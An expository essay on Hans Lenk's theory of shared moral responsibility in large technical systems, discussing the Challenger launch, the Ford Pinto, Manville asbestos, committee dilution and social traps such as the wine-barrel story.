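# Hans Lenk on Shared Responsibility in Large Technical Systems

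## Lenk's concept of responsibility and the problem he set out to solve

Hans Lenk (1935–2024) was a German philosopher of technology who argued that a person's moral responsibility for a harm does not shrink because many others contributed to it. He was professor of philosophy at Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003 and died there in July 2024. He also rowed in the German eight that won Olympic gold in Rome in 1960. Armin Grunwald (2024), in *On the death of Hans Lenk*, counts him among the pioneers of technology ethics in Germany and notes that he was already working on the ethics of the engineering profession in the early 1970s. Grunwald, who heads the Karlsruhe institute for technology assessment, singles out Lenk's analysis of responsibility as having lasting value for technology assessment.

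Lenk wrote many of his texts on shared responsibility with Matthias Maring, who was an assistant at the Karlsruhe philosophy institute in the 1990s and later edited the book series of the university's centre for the ethics of technology and business. Their joint papers include one on social traps (1990), "A Pie-Model of Moral Responsibility?" (1991) and "Wer soll Verantwortung tragen?" ("Who should bear responsibility?", 1995). Two later articles summarise the position: Lenk and Maring (1996), in *Technikbewertung*, on the assessment of new technologies, and Lenk and Maring (2002), in *Responsibility and Technology*, which covers much of the same material in English.

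"Responsibility" is a recent term in ethics. Heine (2016), in *Technik, Techniker und Verantwortung im 20. Jahrhundert in Deutschland*, reports the philosopher Kurt Bayertz's finding that ethical writings from Aristotle to Kant contain no equivalent term. The word became the usual name for moral problems only from the 1970s, partly because of Hans Jonas's book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979). People debating technology soon treated it as self-explanatory, but Lenk thought it was not. In the opening essay of Maring's collection *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009), he complained of sweeping talk about "technological responsibility" and asked for finer distinctions.

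### A relation with six places

Lenk and Maring begin with the German verb *sich verantworten*, which means to answer for oneself. They take being responsible to mean owing someone an account of one's actions and their results. An observer can report that a person is responsible, but someone with the standing to judge can also hold a person responsible, perhaps for the first time. Lenk and Maring emphasize this act of holding, and they treat responsibility as something people ascribe to one another rather than something a person simply has, like height or weight. A complete ascription specifies six elements. Their example in the English article is an engineer who designs a bridge or a dam.

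| Place in the relation | The engineer who designs a dam |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The engineer |
| For what | The design and its consequences |
| Toward whom | The employer, the client and the public, including people who live below the dam |
| Before which judging body | A court, if the dam breaks |
| By which standard | Technical correctness, safety, cost, feasibility |
| Within which field | Design work, as opposed to the later running of the reservoir |

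In their example, Lenk and Maring name the engineer, the design, the standards and the people to whom the engineer answers. They do not mention the court or the limit to design work, but a complete ascription of responsibility has to specify who or what judges the engineer and which area of activity the responsibility covers.

English uses "responsible to" for two relations that the German schema separates. *Gegenüber* introduces the people who have a claim on the engineer, such as a client, and *vor* introduces whoever passes judgement, such as a court. The families below the dam have a claim to a safe design but rarely get to judge it, while a supervisor may well have a claim and also judge. A supervisor who approves the drawings judges the engineer's work by one set of standards, and the approval does not settle what the engineer owes to anyone else. The same design can meet the employer's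 cost requirements and still be unsafe for people in the valley. Asking whether the engineer was responsible therefore requires specifying for what, toward whom and by which standard.

The schema does not determine what belongs in each of its six places. Two people can accept all six and still disagree about the right standard or the right judge, which are usually the things in dispute. Lenk and Maring concede that responsibility for the result of an action is at first only a "formal" pattern, which acquires content when someone connects it with the norms of a role, of morality or of law.

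### Four kinds of responsibility

Lenk therefore distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. Action responsibility is responsibility for one's actions and their consequences. It also covers omissions. A dam may break because someone made a wrong calculation or because nobody checked it. Role responsibility comes with a job, office or task. Its holder can delegate it, but according to Lenk and Maring, the person who delegates it may still be responsible. Legal responsibility depends on statute and contract, and can fall on people who did not cause the harm, as when parents are liable for damage done by their children.

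Moral responsibility is answerability for effects on the well-being of others. Lenk and Maring borrow this idea from the American philosopher John Ladd, who described a relation between persons in which one party does something, or ought to do or refrain from something, that affects another's well-being in an important respect. Moral responsibility applies to anyone in the same situation, and nobody can delegate it. Lenk preferred the term "universal moral responsibility" to distinguish it, as he wrote in his essay in Maring's volume, from the sort of morality that the Mafia also has.

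In 1996 Lenk treats the four kinds of responsibility as parallel, with religious responsibility as a possible fifth for believers. By 2002 he treats action responsibility as the abstract pattern that the other three make concrete. The change does not affect how he uses the distinction. In both versions the kinds are tools of analysis that overlap in real cases, and conflicts of responsibility typically arise where they overlap.

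Lenk's discussion of the Ford Pinto shows such a conflict. The Pinto was an American small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could tear open when another car struck it from behind. As Lenk tells the story, the company declined to fit a protective part costing eleven dollars, and a senior engineer later explained that anyone who had kept raising the matter with the head of the firm would have lost his job. Lenk judges that the engineers did not violate their role responsibility, since they followed instructions. But he says they "failed" morally, in a certain sense, because they neither kept up their criticism nor took the defect to the public once the firm had blocked them. He puts "failed" in quotation marks and asks, without answering, whether one may say this of people who merely did not behave heroically.

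The distinction is useful in this case because, with only one concept of responsibility, the engineers would have to be judged either dutiful or guilty. It does not by itself establish which duty should take priority, so Lenk and Maring offer fifteen priority rules. One is that moral responsibility generally takes precedence over role responsibility. The rules hold only *prima facie*, meaning that a weightier moral obligation can override them. An engineer in a case like the Pinto's can use them to decide which duty to favor, but they do not specify how much he must be willing to lose.

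### Blame for the past, care for the future

After a disaster, people usually ask whose fault it was. Lenk considered this question legitimate, but he wrote in 2009 that public debate and the courts still treat responsibility too much as the search for a scapegoat after the event. He wanted more attention paid to a question he thought was more useful, namely who is responsible for preventing disasters, for example by making sure that a dam holds.

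Lenk again draws mainly on Ladd here, whose essay on the 1984 chemical plant leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, appeared in German in a volume Lenk and Maring edited in 1992. In the account Lenk and Maring adopt from Ladd, blame attaches to a particular party and excludes others, while moral responsibility can be forward-looking, comes in degrees and can be held by many parties at once. If an investigator concludes that the contractor alone caused a dam's collapse, for example, the engineer is cleared. But if the dam still stands and the engineer, the contractor and the inspector each know of a crack, each has reason to act, and the inspector's responsibility does not relieve the engineer of his.

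Lenk's word for this is co-responsibility (*Mitverantwortung*), the responsibility each person bears for something done or caused together with others. A version of the idea appears in the German engineers' association's 2002 code of ethics, which Heine quotes. Under the code, engineers who work alone are responsible for the consequences of their work, and those who divide the labour are co-responsible. Heine does not trace the clause to Lenk, but ranks Lenk and his colleague Günter Ropohl among the best-known German-language writers on the subject.

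When responsibility is open to everybody, there is a risk that no particular person will hold it. Lenk and Maring guard against this by tying responsibility to what a person can do and know. They write that great power and great knowledge make responsibility active, as does the approach to a threshold of harm. Lenk had made a related point in 1979, the year of Jonas's book, when he argued that wider possibilities of action bring wider responsibilities. Considering power and knowledge narrows the circle of responsible people somewhat, since a passer-by who does not know the dam is cracked is not in the inspector's position. But this criterion is still much vaguer than a job description and leaves room for excuses.

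### Organized irresponsibility

People in large organizations have many excuses of this kind. Lenk and Maring diagnose big technical and commercial projects with what is commonly called "organized irresponsibility", in which work is so divided that nobody seems answerable for the result.

In German the phrase is associated above all with the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who made *die organisierte Unverantwortlichkeit* the subtitle of *Gegengifte* ("Antidotes") (Beck, 1988). A church academy held a conference on it in November 1989, documented in Evangelische Akademie Hofgeismar's *Organisierte Unverantwortlichkeit* (1991), so the expression was in circulation well before Lenk and Maring's article. They do not cite Beck, however. They present the phrase as something people often say, and they use the noun *Verantwortungslosigkeit* instead of his *Unverantwortlichkeit*. Beck is the likely source,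 perhaps at second hand, but the article does not confirm this. He was also not the first to use the expression. Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, points back to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who in 1951 called organized irresponsibility "a leading characteristic of modern industrial societies everywhere".

The three uses differ in subject. Mills was writing about power that had become anonymous, so that people could no longer see who ruled them. Beck, as Galantino explains him, meant a system whose members jointly produce risks and avoid being held responsible for them, partly because courts have trouble with harm they cannot trace to a single agent. Lenk and Maring describe projects on which hundreds or thousands of people work, divided by rank and specialty. Each contributes a tiny part, often one that nobody can pick out in the finished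 product. Because the whole is complex and the contributors are anonymous, responsibility seems to vanish. Beck's phrase was still in use in 2015, when a commentator cited by Heine applied it to Volkswagen after the company's manipulation of diesel engines came to light.

The word "seems" is important in that account. Lenk and Maring also write that these conditions bring about a *factual* diffusion of individual responsibility, which sounds like an admission that it really does diminish. The two statements are consistent if one distinguishes, as before, between reporting responsibility and holding someone to it. Fewer people in a large project are in fact called to account, and fewer feel that they should be, but it does not follow that fewer ought to be. On this reading, organized irresponsibility is a failure of practice that better practice could repair, and anyone who infers from it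 that the engineers have no duty mistakes a description for a norm.

Lenk and Maring divide the difficulty into two problems. The dilution problem (*Verwässerungsproblem*) is that, within an organization, each person's responsibility seems to shrink as more people take part. The cumulation problem (*Kumulationsproblem*) is that uncoordinated acts, each harmless or nearly so, together cause serious harm.

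Lenk and Maring respond to dilution by claiming that moral responsibility is "not really divisible" but is "open to sharing". They accept that the duty to compensate, which is legal responsibility, can often be divided. If a court orders ten people to pay for a broken dam, each can pay a tenth, and an eleventh debtor would reduce everyone's share. They deny that moral responsibility works the same way. This denial needs an argument, because it is natural to think of responsibility as a fixed quantity split among the people who hold it.

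They add that an ethics confined to individuals is not enough, and Lenk's account of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in San Francisco suggests why. Three engineers warned during the planning phase that the automatic train control had serious faults. They told their superiors, then approached the board, and the company dismissed them after a board member informed the local press. A train later crashed because the safety system failed, and several people were hurt. Lenk holds that the three took their moral responsibility seriously and kept to the proper channels, although by his own account they concealed from management that they had prompted the board member to step in. He observes in Maring's volume that nobody can count on morality at work becoming widespread if it requires martyrdom. One case does not prove the general claim, but it shows that individual virtue can be ineffective.

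Lenk and Maring still call personal moral responsibility the model for every other kind, and they warn against the extreme of a collectivist or wholly politicized morality. They want organizations, professional associations and laws to take on responsibilities of their own while individual members keep theirs.

In 2002 they described their rules for distributing responsibility as working hypotheses. They also hold that co-responsibility varies with a person's power, influence, knowledge and place in the hierarchy, so "undivided" in their claim about sharing cannot mean "equal". The claim commits them only to the view that adding another participant does not by itself reduce what anyone already involved has to answer for. The claim about individual ethics would be false if everyone fulfilling all their personal duties were always enough to prevent the harm.

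## The Challenger launch and the research team: sharing responsibility among members

Lenk began several articles on shared responsibility with the loss of the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after takeoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Lenk (1998) gives this account in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber rings sealing the rockets could break in freezing weather. Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly led the protest, and Robert Lund, whom Lenk calls the deputy director of engineering, supported them. A more senior engineer, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave in and passed his consent to NASA's project leader,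 who approved the launch without mentioning any doubts. McDonald and Boisjoly were later moved to another department, which they saw as a kind of punishment.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) agrees with this outline but differs in details that affect who was responsible. In a telephone conference with NASA on the evening before the launch, Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented his engineers' recommendation not to launch if the seals would be colder than 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26 °F (−3 °C). The engineers mainly feared that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly to close the joint. George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

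Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers, including Mason, Lund and Joseph Kilminster, then decided in favor of launching, and Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. The Commission later traced the accident to the destruction of the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster.

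In Lenk's version, one NASA leader keeps quiet. According to the Commission, the people who gave final approval did not know of the warning. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. The officials above him never learned of the original recommendation, and the Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

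Lenk asks whether everyone involved was responsible, or only NASA and no individual, or each person to a certain degree. If responsibility was a matter of degree, he also asks how much each person bore.

### Ten working hypotheses

Lenk and Maring answer with ten working hypotheses, which they published in several versions. In brief, they are:

1. Only general rules for distributing responsibility are possible.
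2. Each case needs provisos for its special conditions.
3. The distribution depends on the organization's structure and on how it decides, for example by majority or unanimously.
4. Responsibility toward outsiders depends on that structure and on each person's influence, control and contribution.
5. Responsibility toward colleagues is mainly accountability to superiors.
6. People can delegate tasks, though they may remain responsible for them. In general they cannot delegate moral responsibility.
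7. Responsibility for consequences comes mainly from what each person contributed, and having followed an order does not generally excuse anyone.
8. Role responsibility arises from informal as well as formal roles.
9. Moral responsibility grows with power, influence and knowledge. One person's can be greater than another's, but percentages are the wrong way to express it, and it does not disappear as more people take part.
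10. Legal responsibility follows its own rules.

The testimony makes it possible to apply the hypotheses to each person in the Challenger case, though Lenk and Maring do not do so themselves. Mason could change Lund's role that evening by asking him to act as a manager, but he could not relieve him of his moral responsibility. Lenk denies that engineering and business have separate ethics, so Lund had the same moral duty whether he acted as an engineer or as a manager. If Lund took the request as an order, that would not generally excuse him either.

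Lund and the other three managers had heard the objections and had the power to prevent the launch, because Hardy had said he would not overrule the contractor. Boisjoly knew more about the seals than they did but had much less authority. The ninth hypothesis therefore supports the judgement that Lund was more responsible than Boisjoly, but it does not support assigning him an exact share of the responsibility, such as 30 percent.

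It is harder to say whether Boisjoly owed anything more. He told the Commission that management was entitled to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he felt he had done all he could. This describes his role responsibility well. Lenk was not satisfied with such an answer from the Ford Pinto engineers, but Boisjoly had argued his case until the managers stopped listening. His knowledge increases his responsibility and his lack of power reduces it, but the hypotheses contain no rule for weighing the two.

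The officials who gave final approval were in the opposite position: they had the most authority but did not know about the recommendation. They had delegated the review of the boosters to others, but according to the sixth hypothesis, delegating a task does not necessarily end one's responsibility for it. They can hardly be blamed for ignoring a warning they never received, but they may still have to answer for a system in which such warnings could fail to reach them.

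The priority rules concern what should have counted most that evening. Lenk and Maring adapted the first four of their fifteen rules from the business ethicist Patricia Werhane. These four put basic rights before the avoidance of harm, and the avoidance of harm before benefits. The later rules put moral responsibility before role responsibility, the common good before particular interests, and safety before technical and economic considerations. Lenk's chapter in Mieg, Lenk and Parthey (2020), *Wissenschaftsverantwortung*, a yearbook on the responsibility of science, extends the list to twenty. It also quotes the German technical standard behind the safety rule, which gives safety priority "in case of doubt".

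Those words fit the Challenger case closely. Lund testified to the Commission that contractors had always had to show they were ready to fly, but this time he and his colleagues had tried to show NASA that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Under the German standard, serious doubt alone would have been enough to delay the launch. But the rule leaves open how serious the doubt has to be. Mason and Lund remembered a rational discussion of uncertain data, and a manager who sincerely believed the seals had enough margin could have accepted the safety rule and still voted to launch.

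### Committees of four and forty

If responsibility were a fixed quantity divided equally, each member of a committee of four that approved an unsafe design would bear 25 percent of it, while each member of a committee of forty that approved the same design would bear 2.5 percent. This is the dilution problem, which Lenk also calls "large committee irresponsibility". He denies that each member's responsibility shrinks as the committee grows, and adds that moral co-responsibility is not open to bargaining.

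There is a good reason to agree with him. If equal division were correct, a chair who expected trouble could invite thirty-six more people and cut everyone's responsibility by nine-tenths, without making the design any safer. But Lenk and Maring themselves give little argument that would persuade someone who doesn't share their intuition. Their 2002 article says it is "intuitively justified" that co-responsibility does not disappear, and their parallel text, *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, calls this "morally required".

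Lenk also says that people are co-responsible in proportion to their practical influence. This seems to divide responsibility among the members after all, because a member of a committee of forty usually has less influence than a member of a committee of four. But it necessarily does so only if influence is a share of a fixed total, so that each new member must take some from the others. Influence can also mean what a person is able to bring about or prevent, which need not add up to any particular sum. If a committee has to be unanimous, each member can block a design, whether there are four members or forty.

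The Challenger decision was partly like this. Reinartz could probably have prevented the launch by reporting the dispute, but that did not reduce the power of Thiokol's managers to prevent it by keeping to their recommendation.

Majority voting is a harder case for Lenk. Suppose that approval takes more than half the votes and that all the other members vote by tossing a coin. One member's vote then decides the result in 37.5 percent of cases in the committee of four, and in about 12.5 percent in the committee of forty. Each member's influence falls about threefold, much less than the tenfold drop that equal division implies. Lenk could reply that members can also ask for data, argue with one another and make their dissent public. He could also concede that people with less power are less responsible, and insist only that the number of members makes no difference by itself. That would be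 consistent, but it would partly excuse members of large committees after all.

Lenk admitted that "there is still much work to be done" to combine grading responsibility by influence with the claim that responsibility does not vanish. He planned to do some of this work with Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser in North Carolina. They wanted to measure how central each person is to a decision using graph theory, which represents people as points connected by lines. They also planned to use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method devised by Thomas Saaty that converts comparisons between pairs of items into numerical weights.

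In the usual form of Saaty's method, the weights add up to one. If they stood for amounts of responsibility, their total would be fixed, which Lenk has to avoid, and they would be percentages, contrary to the recommendation in the ninth hypothesis. A simple count of the colleagues whom a person can directly influence avoids both problems, but it does not measure how strong the influence is. Lenk still describes grading responsibility by influence and knowledge as an idea that someone needs to work out in his chapter for Mieg and colleagues, written more than twenty years later.

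In the same chapter, Lenk accepts as a fact of social psychology that the more people work in a group, the less responsible each feels, but he says that morality must not follow this pattern. He blurs the difference between feeling less responsible and being less responsible when he writes that the individual "feels or bears" less responsibility. He also mentions studies of American Mount Everest expeditions, in which groups made riskier decisions than their members would have made alone, an effect psychologists call the risky shift. The article by J. A. F. Stoner that Lenk cites has "risky and cautious shifts" in its title, so groups evidently do not always move toward risk.

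Even if being in a group weakens people's sense of responsibility, that would only show how they behave, and they might still be fully answerable for what they do. But organizations would then need ways to strengthen that sense, such as the parliamentary votes by name that Lenk mentions.

### Inspectors and researchers

In 1972, three inspectors at an aircraft plant in Long Beach, California, approved modifications to the cargo door lock of a DC-10 airliner, although nobody had done the work. The plane, which belonged to a Turkish airline, crashed near Paris in 1974. Lenk and Maring use the case to illustrate indirect moral responsibility, in which harm comes later and may also depend on what other people do.

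A plant may employ several inspectors so that one can catch what another misses. If each additional inspector reduced the responsibility of the others, the extra check would give all of them a reason to be less careful. Lenk's test for omissions avoids this result. It counts a person's failure to act as a cause of the damage if acting would have prevented it. (He calls such a failure "causally sufficient", although the test identifies a necessary condition.) If any one of the inspectors could have kept the plane in the plant by refusing to sign, all three meet the test. The case also shows that responsibility does not simply rise with rank, since the three inspectors were not senior but briefly had a power to stop the plane that most of their superiors lacked.

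The inspectors could have learned the truth by looking at the door, but researchers often have no comparable way to learn what their results will lead to. Lenk wrote about their responsibility in a 1985 essay and returned to its theses in his 1998 article. In the essay's title, he says that co-responsibility is to be borne *anteilig*, in science too. The word normally means "in shares" or "pro rata", which fits badly with his view that moral responsibility is not really divisible.

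His example is from gene biology. If bacteria produced in a laboratory have harmful effects that the scientists could not possibly have predicted, he writes, moral responsibility cannot remain with those individual scientists alone. He also says that nobody can be morally responsible for something they could not have known. The scientists may have caused the damage, and the law may require them to pay for it, but that does not mean they did anything morally wrong.

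How much they ought to have known is disputed. In his chapter for Mieg and colleagues, Lenk describes the biochemist Ernst Chain's view that scientists are not responsible for what other people do with their discoveries. Chain argued that holding them responsible would mean demanding that they know the result of an investigation before they begin it. He applied this even to scientists who develop weapons. The philosopher Andrew Belsey accepted that nobody can demand correct predictions, but thought that scientists in dangerous fields can be expected to estimate the likely results. Belsey's view is more convincing because, although Chain's argument works for a discovery with no known use, a weapons researcher knows the intended use from the start.

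Lenk looks for a position between these two, which he calls co-responsibility without sole responsibility. He does not hold Otto Hahn, who co-discovered nuclear fission, responsible for the development of the atomic bomb, but he does consider Edward Teller co-responsible for the hydrogen bomb. In *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology*, a report on their research project, Lenk and Maring say that it is as unrealistic to think of scientists as completely neutral as to hold them solely responsible for every application.

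Tying responsibility to knowledge creates a problem for teams, because a researcher could reduce his responsibility by not asking what his colleagues are doing. Suppose a chemist knows that a new compound does not break down in water, and a biologist on the same team knows that it is poisonous to fish. Neither can foresee the harm from his own results alone, but they could foresee it together. Lenk's emphasis on prevention offers a partial answer. In Lenk and Maring's parallel text, engineers in charge of quality control have an active duty to search for possible dangers. If researchers have a similar duty, the chemist and the biologist should have shared their results, and neither is excused by his ignorance of what the other had found.

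Some harm would remain unforeseeable even then. Lenk considers the philosopher Paul Thompson's proposal that exposing other people to a risk is an action for which one is responsible. A team that released a new organism without adequate tests would have to answer for taking the risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm that followed. Lenk calls this the "decisive new approach", but adds that applying it to groups would require workable models of how members share responsibility, the part of his own theory he had not finished.

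### Remedies inside the organization

Lenk and Maring suggest that organizations counteract irresponsibility in large committees by consulting outside experts, setting up review boards and an office of internal control, and officially appointing a devil's advocate to speak for dissenting opinions. They also want legal support for employees who face pressure over their ethical standards. In a later chapter for Mieg and colleagues, Lenk calls for protecting whistleblowers who report wrongdoing or danger in their own organizations. He is more skeptical about a permanent ethics commission for all of science, because it would have to foresee discoveries and their consequences, which no group of experts can do.

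NASA already had an elaborate system of reviews. Before each flight, contractors certified their equipment in writing, and several levels of management then reviewed the results. The Commission found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger, but that important concerns had not reached the top. Boisjoly and Thompson had already done much of what a devil's advocate would have done. An official dissenter with direct access to the people who gave final approval might have made a difference, but the managers could have overruled one who could speak only at the Thiokol meeting, as they overruled Boisjoly and Thompson.

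The objection to such remedies is that they depend on the organization at fault, whose managers choose the dissenter, decide which experts to consult and pay them. In his chapter for Mieg and colleagues, Lenk repeats a story from the physicist Werner Buckel about a senior politician who said he could get a favorable expert report on anything if he was willing to pay enough. An employer can also punish a whistleblower without dismissing him, as the transfer of McDonald and Boisjoly suggests.

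Lenk sees part of this problem. He notes that people who obey a code of ethics are often at a disadvantage to those who secretly break it, and concludes that codes need other institutions to enforce them. He also calls for a moral balance of powers, modeled on the separation of legislature, executive and courts. He wants such checks on those in charge of large technical projects, particularly when the state runs the project. This was the case with Challenger, where the same government agency employed the contractor, disputed its advice and approved the launch.

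## An asbestos company and a barrel of water: responsibility beyond single persons

By the time the American asbestos producer Manville had to answer for its decisions, the people who had made them were gone, whereas investigators of the Challenger accident could question those who had decided to launch. According to Lenk and Maring, Manville was already producing asbestos in the 1930s, fully aware that it harmed the workers, who developed lung cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, unusually often. The company did not warn them, and it defended continued production by citing the military importance of asbestos and US national security. The workers had no legal remedy until after the Second World War, and the board had long since changed. Lenk and Maring write that the firm had to stay in business and set aside all the profit it made up to the opening of the settlement to compensate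 surviving victims and the families of the dead.

Lenk and Maring cite no source for these details, and they place the harm in the 1930s in one passage and during the war in another. But their argument requires only that the company knew and kept quiet, and that its later directors had no part in either.

Lenk and Maring say nobody can hold the new directors morally responsible, as individuals, for harm they had nothing to do with. But the injured workers still have a claim, and if no present director owes them anything, the company itself must owe it. Lenk and Maring phrase this last step as a question, though they plainly expect the answer to be yes. They add the motto *in dubio pro patiente* ("when in doubt, for the sufferer"), a variation on the rule that courts should decide doubtful cases in favor of the accused.

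The old directors no doubt owed the workers compensation, but the workers' claim does not lapse when the last of those directors dies. The new directors did take on the debt with the job, as part of their role responsibility, but this supports Lenk and Maring's view rather than undermining it. The new directors have a duty to pay the workers out of the company's money, not their own savings, which makes sense only if the debt is the company's.

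A harder objection to answer is that this debt is merely legal, like an unpaid invoice that a new board also has to honor. It matters to Lenk and Maring that the law offered the workers nothing at the time, because any debt the company already owed them then could not have been merely legal.

### How a company acts

A company can act only if people act. Lenk and Maring call the organization's action secondary and the people's actions primary. When a parliament passes a law, its members vote, and no member passes the law alone. Lenk and Maring are willing to call the parliament's act a kind of social fiction, but one with real effects, since people have to obey the law.

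They distinguish a company's responsibility from the moral responsibility of a group, such as the committees of four and forty, which can be traced back to the people who took part. A company's responsibility always depends on something people did, but it need not be traceable to anyone still at the company.

Lenk would first establish what the company owes to outsiders, its external responsibility, and then how responsibility is distributed among its members, its internal responsibility. At Manville, the internal questions include who knew about the disease and who decided to say nothing. The workers do not fit neatly into this scheme because they belonged to the organization that harmed them, but their claim against it puts them in much the same position as outsiders. Lenk also allows that the company, its members or both may be responsible, and he requires a separate justification for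 blaming any individual. The old board and the company could therefore both be responsible for the silence, while only the company remains responsible once the board has changed.

Lenk and Maring argue that a company can be held responsible even if, as many philosophers would object, it is not a person. For them, the central question is how to steer a company's conduct and the way it distributes decisions internally, rather than whether it is a person in a metaphysical sense. This fits their view that responsibility is something people ascribe to one another.

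The appeal to steering fits the Manville case less well, because steering concerns future conduct, while the workers' claim arises from past conduct. If Manville had given up asbestos for good and no other company had paid attention to the case, penalizing it would have steered nobody, but the workers would still have had their claim. Usefulness also isn't enough to establish responsibility. A farmer steers cattle with an electric fence without thinking them responsible for where they graze. Lenk and Maring often write "moral or morality-like" responsibility, and the weaker term, "morality-like", is easier to defend.

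### Persons, secondary agents and public shame

The American philosopher Peter French went further, arguing that corporations can form and carry out intentions and can therefore be "full-fledged moral persons" with rights and privileges as well as duties (Stahl, 2000, *Das kollektive Subjekt der Verantwortung*). Critics doubted that intentions are enough to make something a person, or that a corporate structure can produce them. Stahl also reports the objection that if corporations were persons, a merger between two of them would be cannibalism.

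Patricia Werhane held that corporations consist only of people but act as secondary agents, which makes them morally accountable. Lenk and Maring took some of their priority rules from her, and their account of secondary action is close to hers. Stahl thinks that Werhane and French differ only in their choice of words, because both hold the company responsible. But the difference is more than verbal if being a person brings rights. Anyone who agrees with French that a company is a person has to consider whether it has a person's claim to decent treatment, while Lenk and Maring can leave that question aside.

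It is a little surprising, then, that French proposed humiliating companies in public. He called this the Hester Prynne sanction, after the heroine of Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*, who has to stand in the pillory for three hours and wear a mark of shame for the rest of her life. Lenk and Maring adopt the idea. Shaming a company damages its reputation, which can deter others and bring about reforms, especially where the law is ineffective, and it can also lead to a boycott. In their example, the owner of the oil platform Brent Spar decided in June 1995 not to sink it in the Atlantic, after consumers had protested and stopped buying the company's products.

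Shaming works best on companies that sell to the public. It would probably have had less effect in the 1930s and 1940s on an asbestos producer that could cite military demand. Companies can also respond by improving their image instead of their conduct, and Lenk and Maring acknowledge that firms often adopt voluntary emission limits for the sake of their image.

### Does blaming the firm protect its managers?

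Stahl disagrees with the many authors who reserve moral responsibility for individuals, some of whom dismiss collective responsibility as careless language or bad metaphysics. He argues that a corporation can outlive all its original members, and that people routinely say Union Carbide was responsible for the gas leak at Bhopal. He also mentions the payments that German companies were making to people who had worked for them as forced laborers in the Second World War. That case closely resembles Manville's, since the managers from that period were long gone. It shows that many people accept this kind of responsibility, though they could be mistaken.

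Stahl's other argument is an analogy. Human beings consist of cells, but nobody concludes that the cells bear a person's responsibility, so a company's responsibility need not belong only to its members. The analogy establishes that a whole can have properties its parts lack. But managers, unlike cells, can be responsible, so blaming only the managers still leaves someone to answer for the harm. The analogy is therefore weakest where the guilty managers are still around and strongest in a case like Manville's.

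Another worry is that, in practice, managers may feel blameless if the company is blamed. Lenk and Maring insist that corporate responsibility supplements personal responsibility and never replaces it. Without personal responsibility, they write, a company's responsibility would be empty. This seems to conflict with their own case, in which no present director is to blame. The two are compatible if the company's responsibility comes from what the old directors did and the new ones are responsible for making sure the company pays. But this reply concerns what ought to happen, and managers may still use the firm to avoid blame. Lenk's demand for a separate justification before blaming an individual might even help them, because outsiders seldom know who decided what.

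Matthias Maring worked on these questions separately, in a 1989 article on models of corporate responsibility and a 2001 book on collective and corporate responsibility. Stahl cites the article when he describes corporations as systems of action, and he largely shares its outlook. Christoph Hubig poses more of a challenge in *Verantwortung für die Technik*, because he thinks an ethics of technology cannot start from individual action at all. He considers it unrealistic to demand that engineers be "moral heroes", since an employer can replace anyone who refuses. He thinks responsibility for the consequences of modern technology must lie with institutions and organizations, because they determine which means people can use and which aims are rewarded or penalized.

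Lenk and Maring agree with much of this, including the need for stronger institutions, but they disagree with Hubig about how much responsibility remains with the individual. Refusing might not have prevented the harm, since someone else would have done the work, but that does not make taking part acceptable. At Manville, a fixed rule that workers must receive all medical findings might well have achieved more than a single courageous doctor, but someone would still have had to follow the rule.

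### A hundred growers and one barrel

Manville had a board that could decide to warn its workers. When many independent people cause harm together, there may be no such body, and the cumulation problem arises. Lenk illustrates it with a story from a 1976 essay by W. A. Jöhr. The wine-growers of a hamlet want to thank their vicar with a barrel of wine, and each agrees to contribute two litres of his best. At the celebration, the vicar is given the first glass and it contains pure water. Lenk does not know whether this ever happened.

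Suppose there are a hundred growers. If one secretly pours in water, the barrel holds 198 litres of wine and two of water, and nobody will taste the difference. Suppose also that two litres of wine cost a grower 10 francs, and that each two-litre portion of wine in the barrel is worth 1 franc to every grower because the whole hamlet enjoys giving a good present. If everyone gives wine, each grower gets 100 francs' worth of satisfaction for 10 francs, a net gain of 90, whereas nobody gains anything if everyone gives water. Yet whatever the others do, each grower is 9 francs better off pouring water than wine.

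Game theorists call this structure a Prisoners' Dilemma, and it is also a social trap. *Social Traps*, an early account of the idea published in *American Psychologist* in 1973, compares such situations to a fish trap because people set out in a direction that later proves unpleasant or lethal and see no easy way back. *Social traps and environmental policy* credits the idea to Platt and applies it to environmental problems. Lenk and Maring, in *Wirtschaftsethik*, put more weight on incentives, defining a social trap as a situation in which structural incentives turn individually rational action into a collectively irrational result.

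Lenk asks who was responsible for the water, as he did with the Challenger launch. The test for omissions that worked for the aircraft inspectors gives a strange answer here, because more cheating can mean fewer culprits. Suppose the vicar notices the water only if more than ten growers have cheated. If exactly eleven have, any one of them could have saved the gift by pouring wine, so all eleven count as causes of the failure. If all hundred have cheated, no single grower could have saved it, so none of them counts as a cause.

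But Lenk also says that people are co-responsible according to their participation. Each grower put in water, whatever the others did, so on this principle all hundred are co-responsible. That verdict is more plausible, but it requires that someone can participate in a harm without being able to prevent it alone. A simpler reason to blame the growers is that each had promised wine.

### Forests, and why appeals fail

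Lenk's main environmental example is the European forests dying from acid rain and erosion. A forest might, for example, tolerate 100 units of a pollutant a year while eighty factories each release 1.5 units, within a legal limit of 2. Together they would release 120 units while obeying the law, and closing any one factory would only reduce the total to 118.5. Lenk identifies this as a main difficulty for the law, since people are not liable for permitted emissions below the threshold. Actual forests are more complicated, because pollutants can reinforce one another and travel far from their source.

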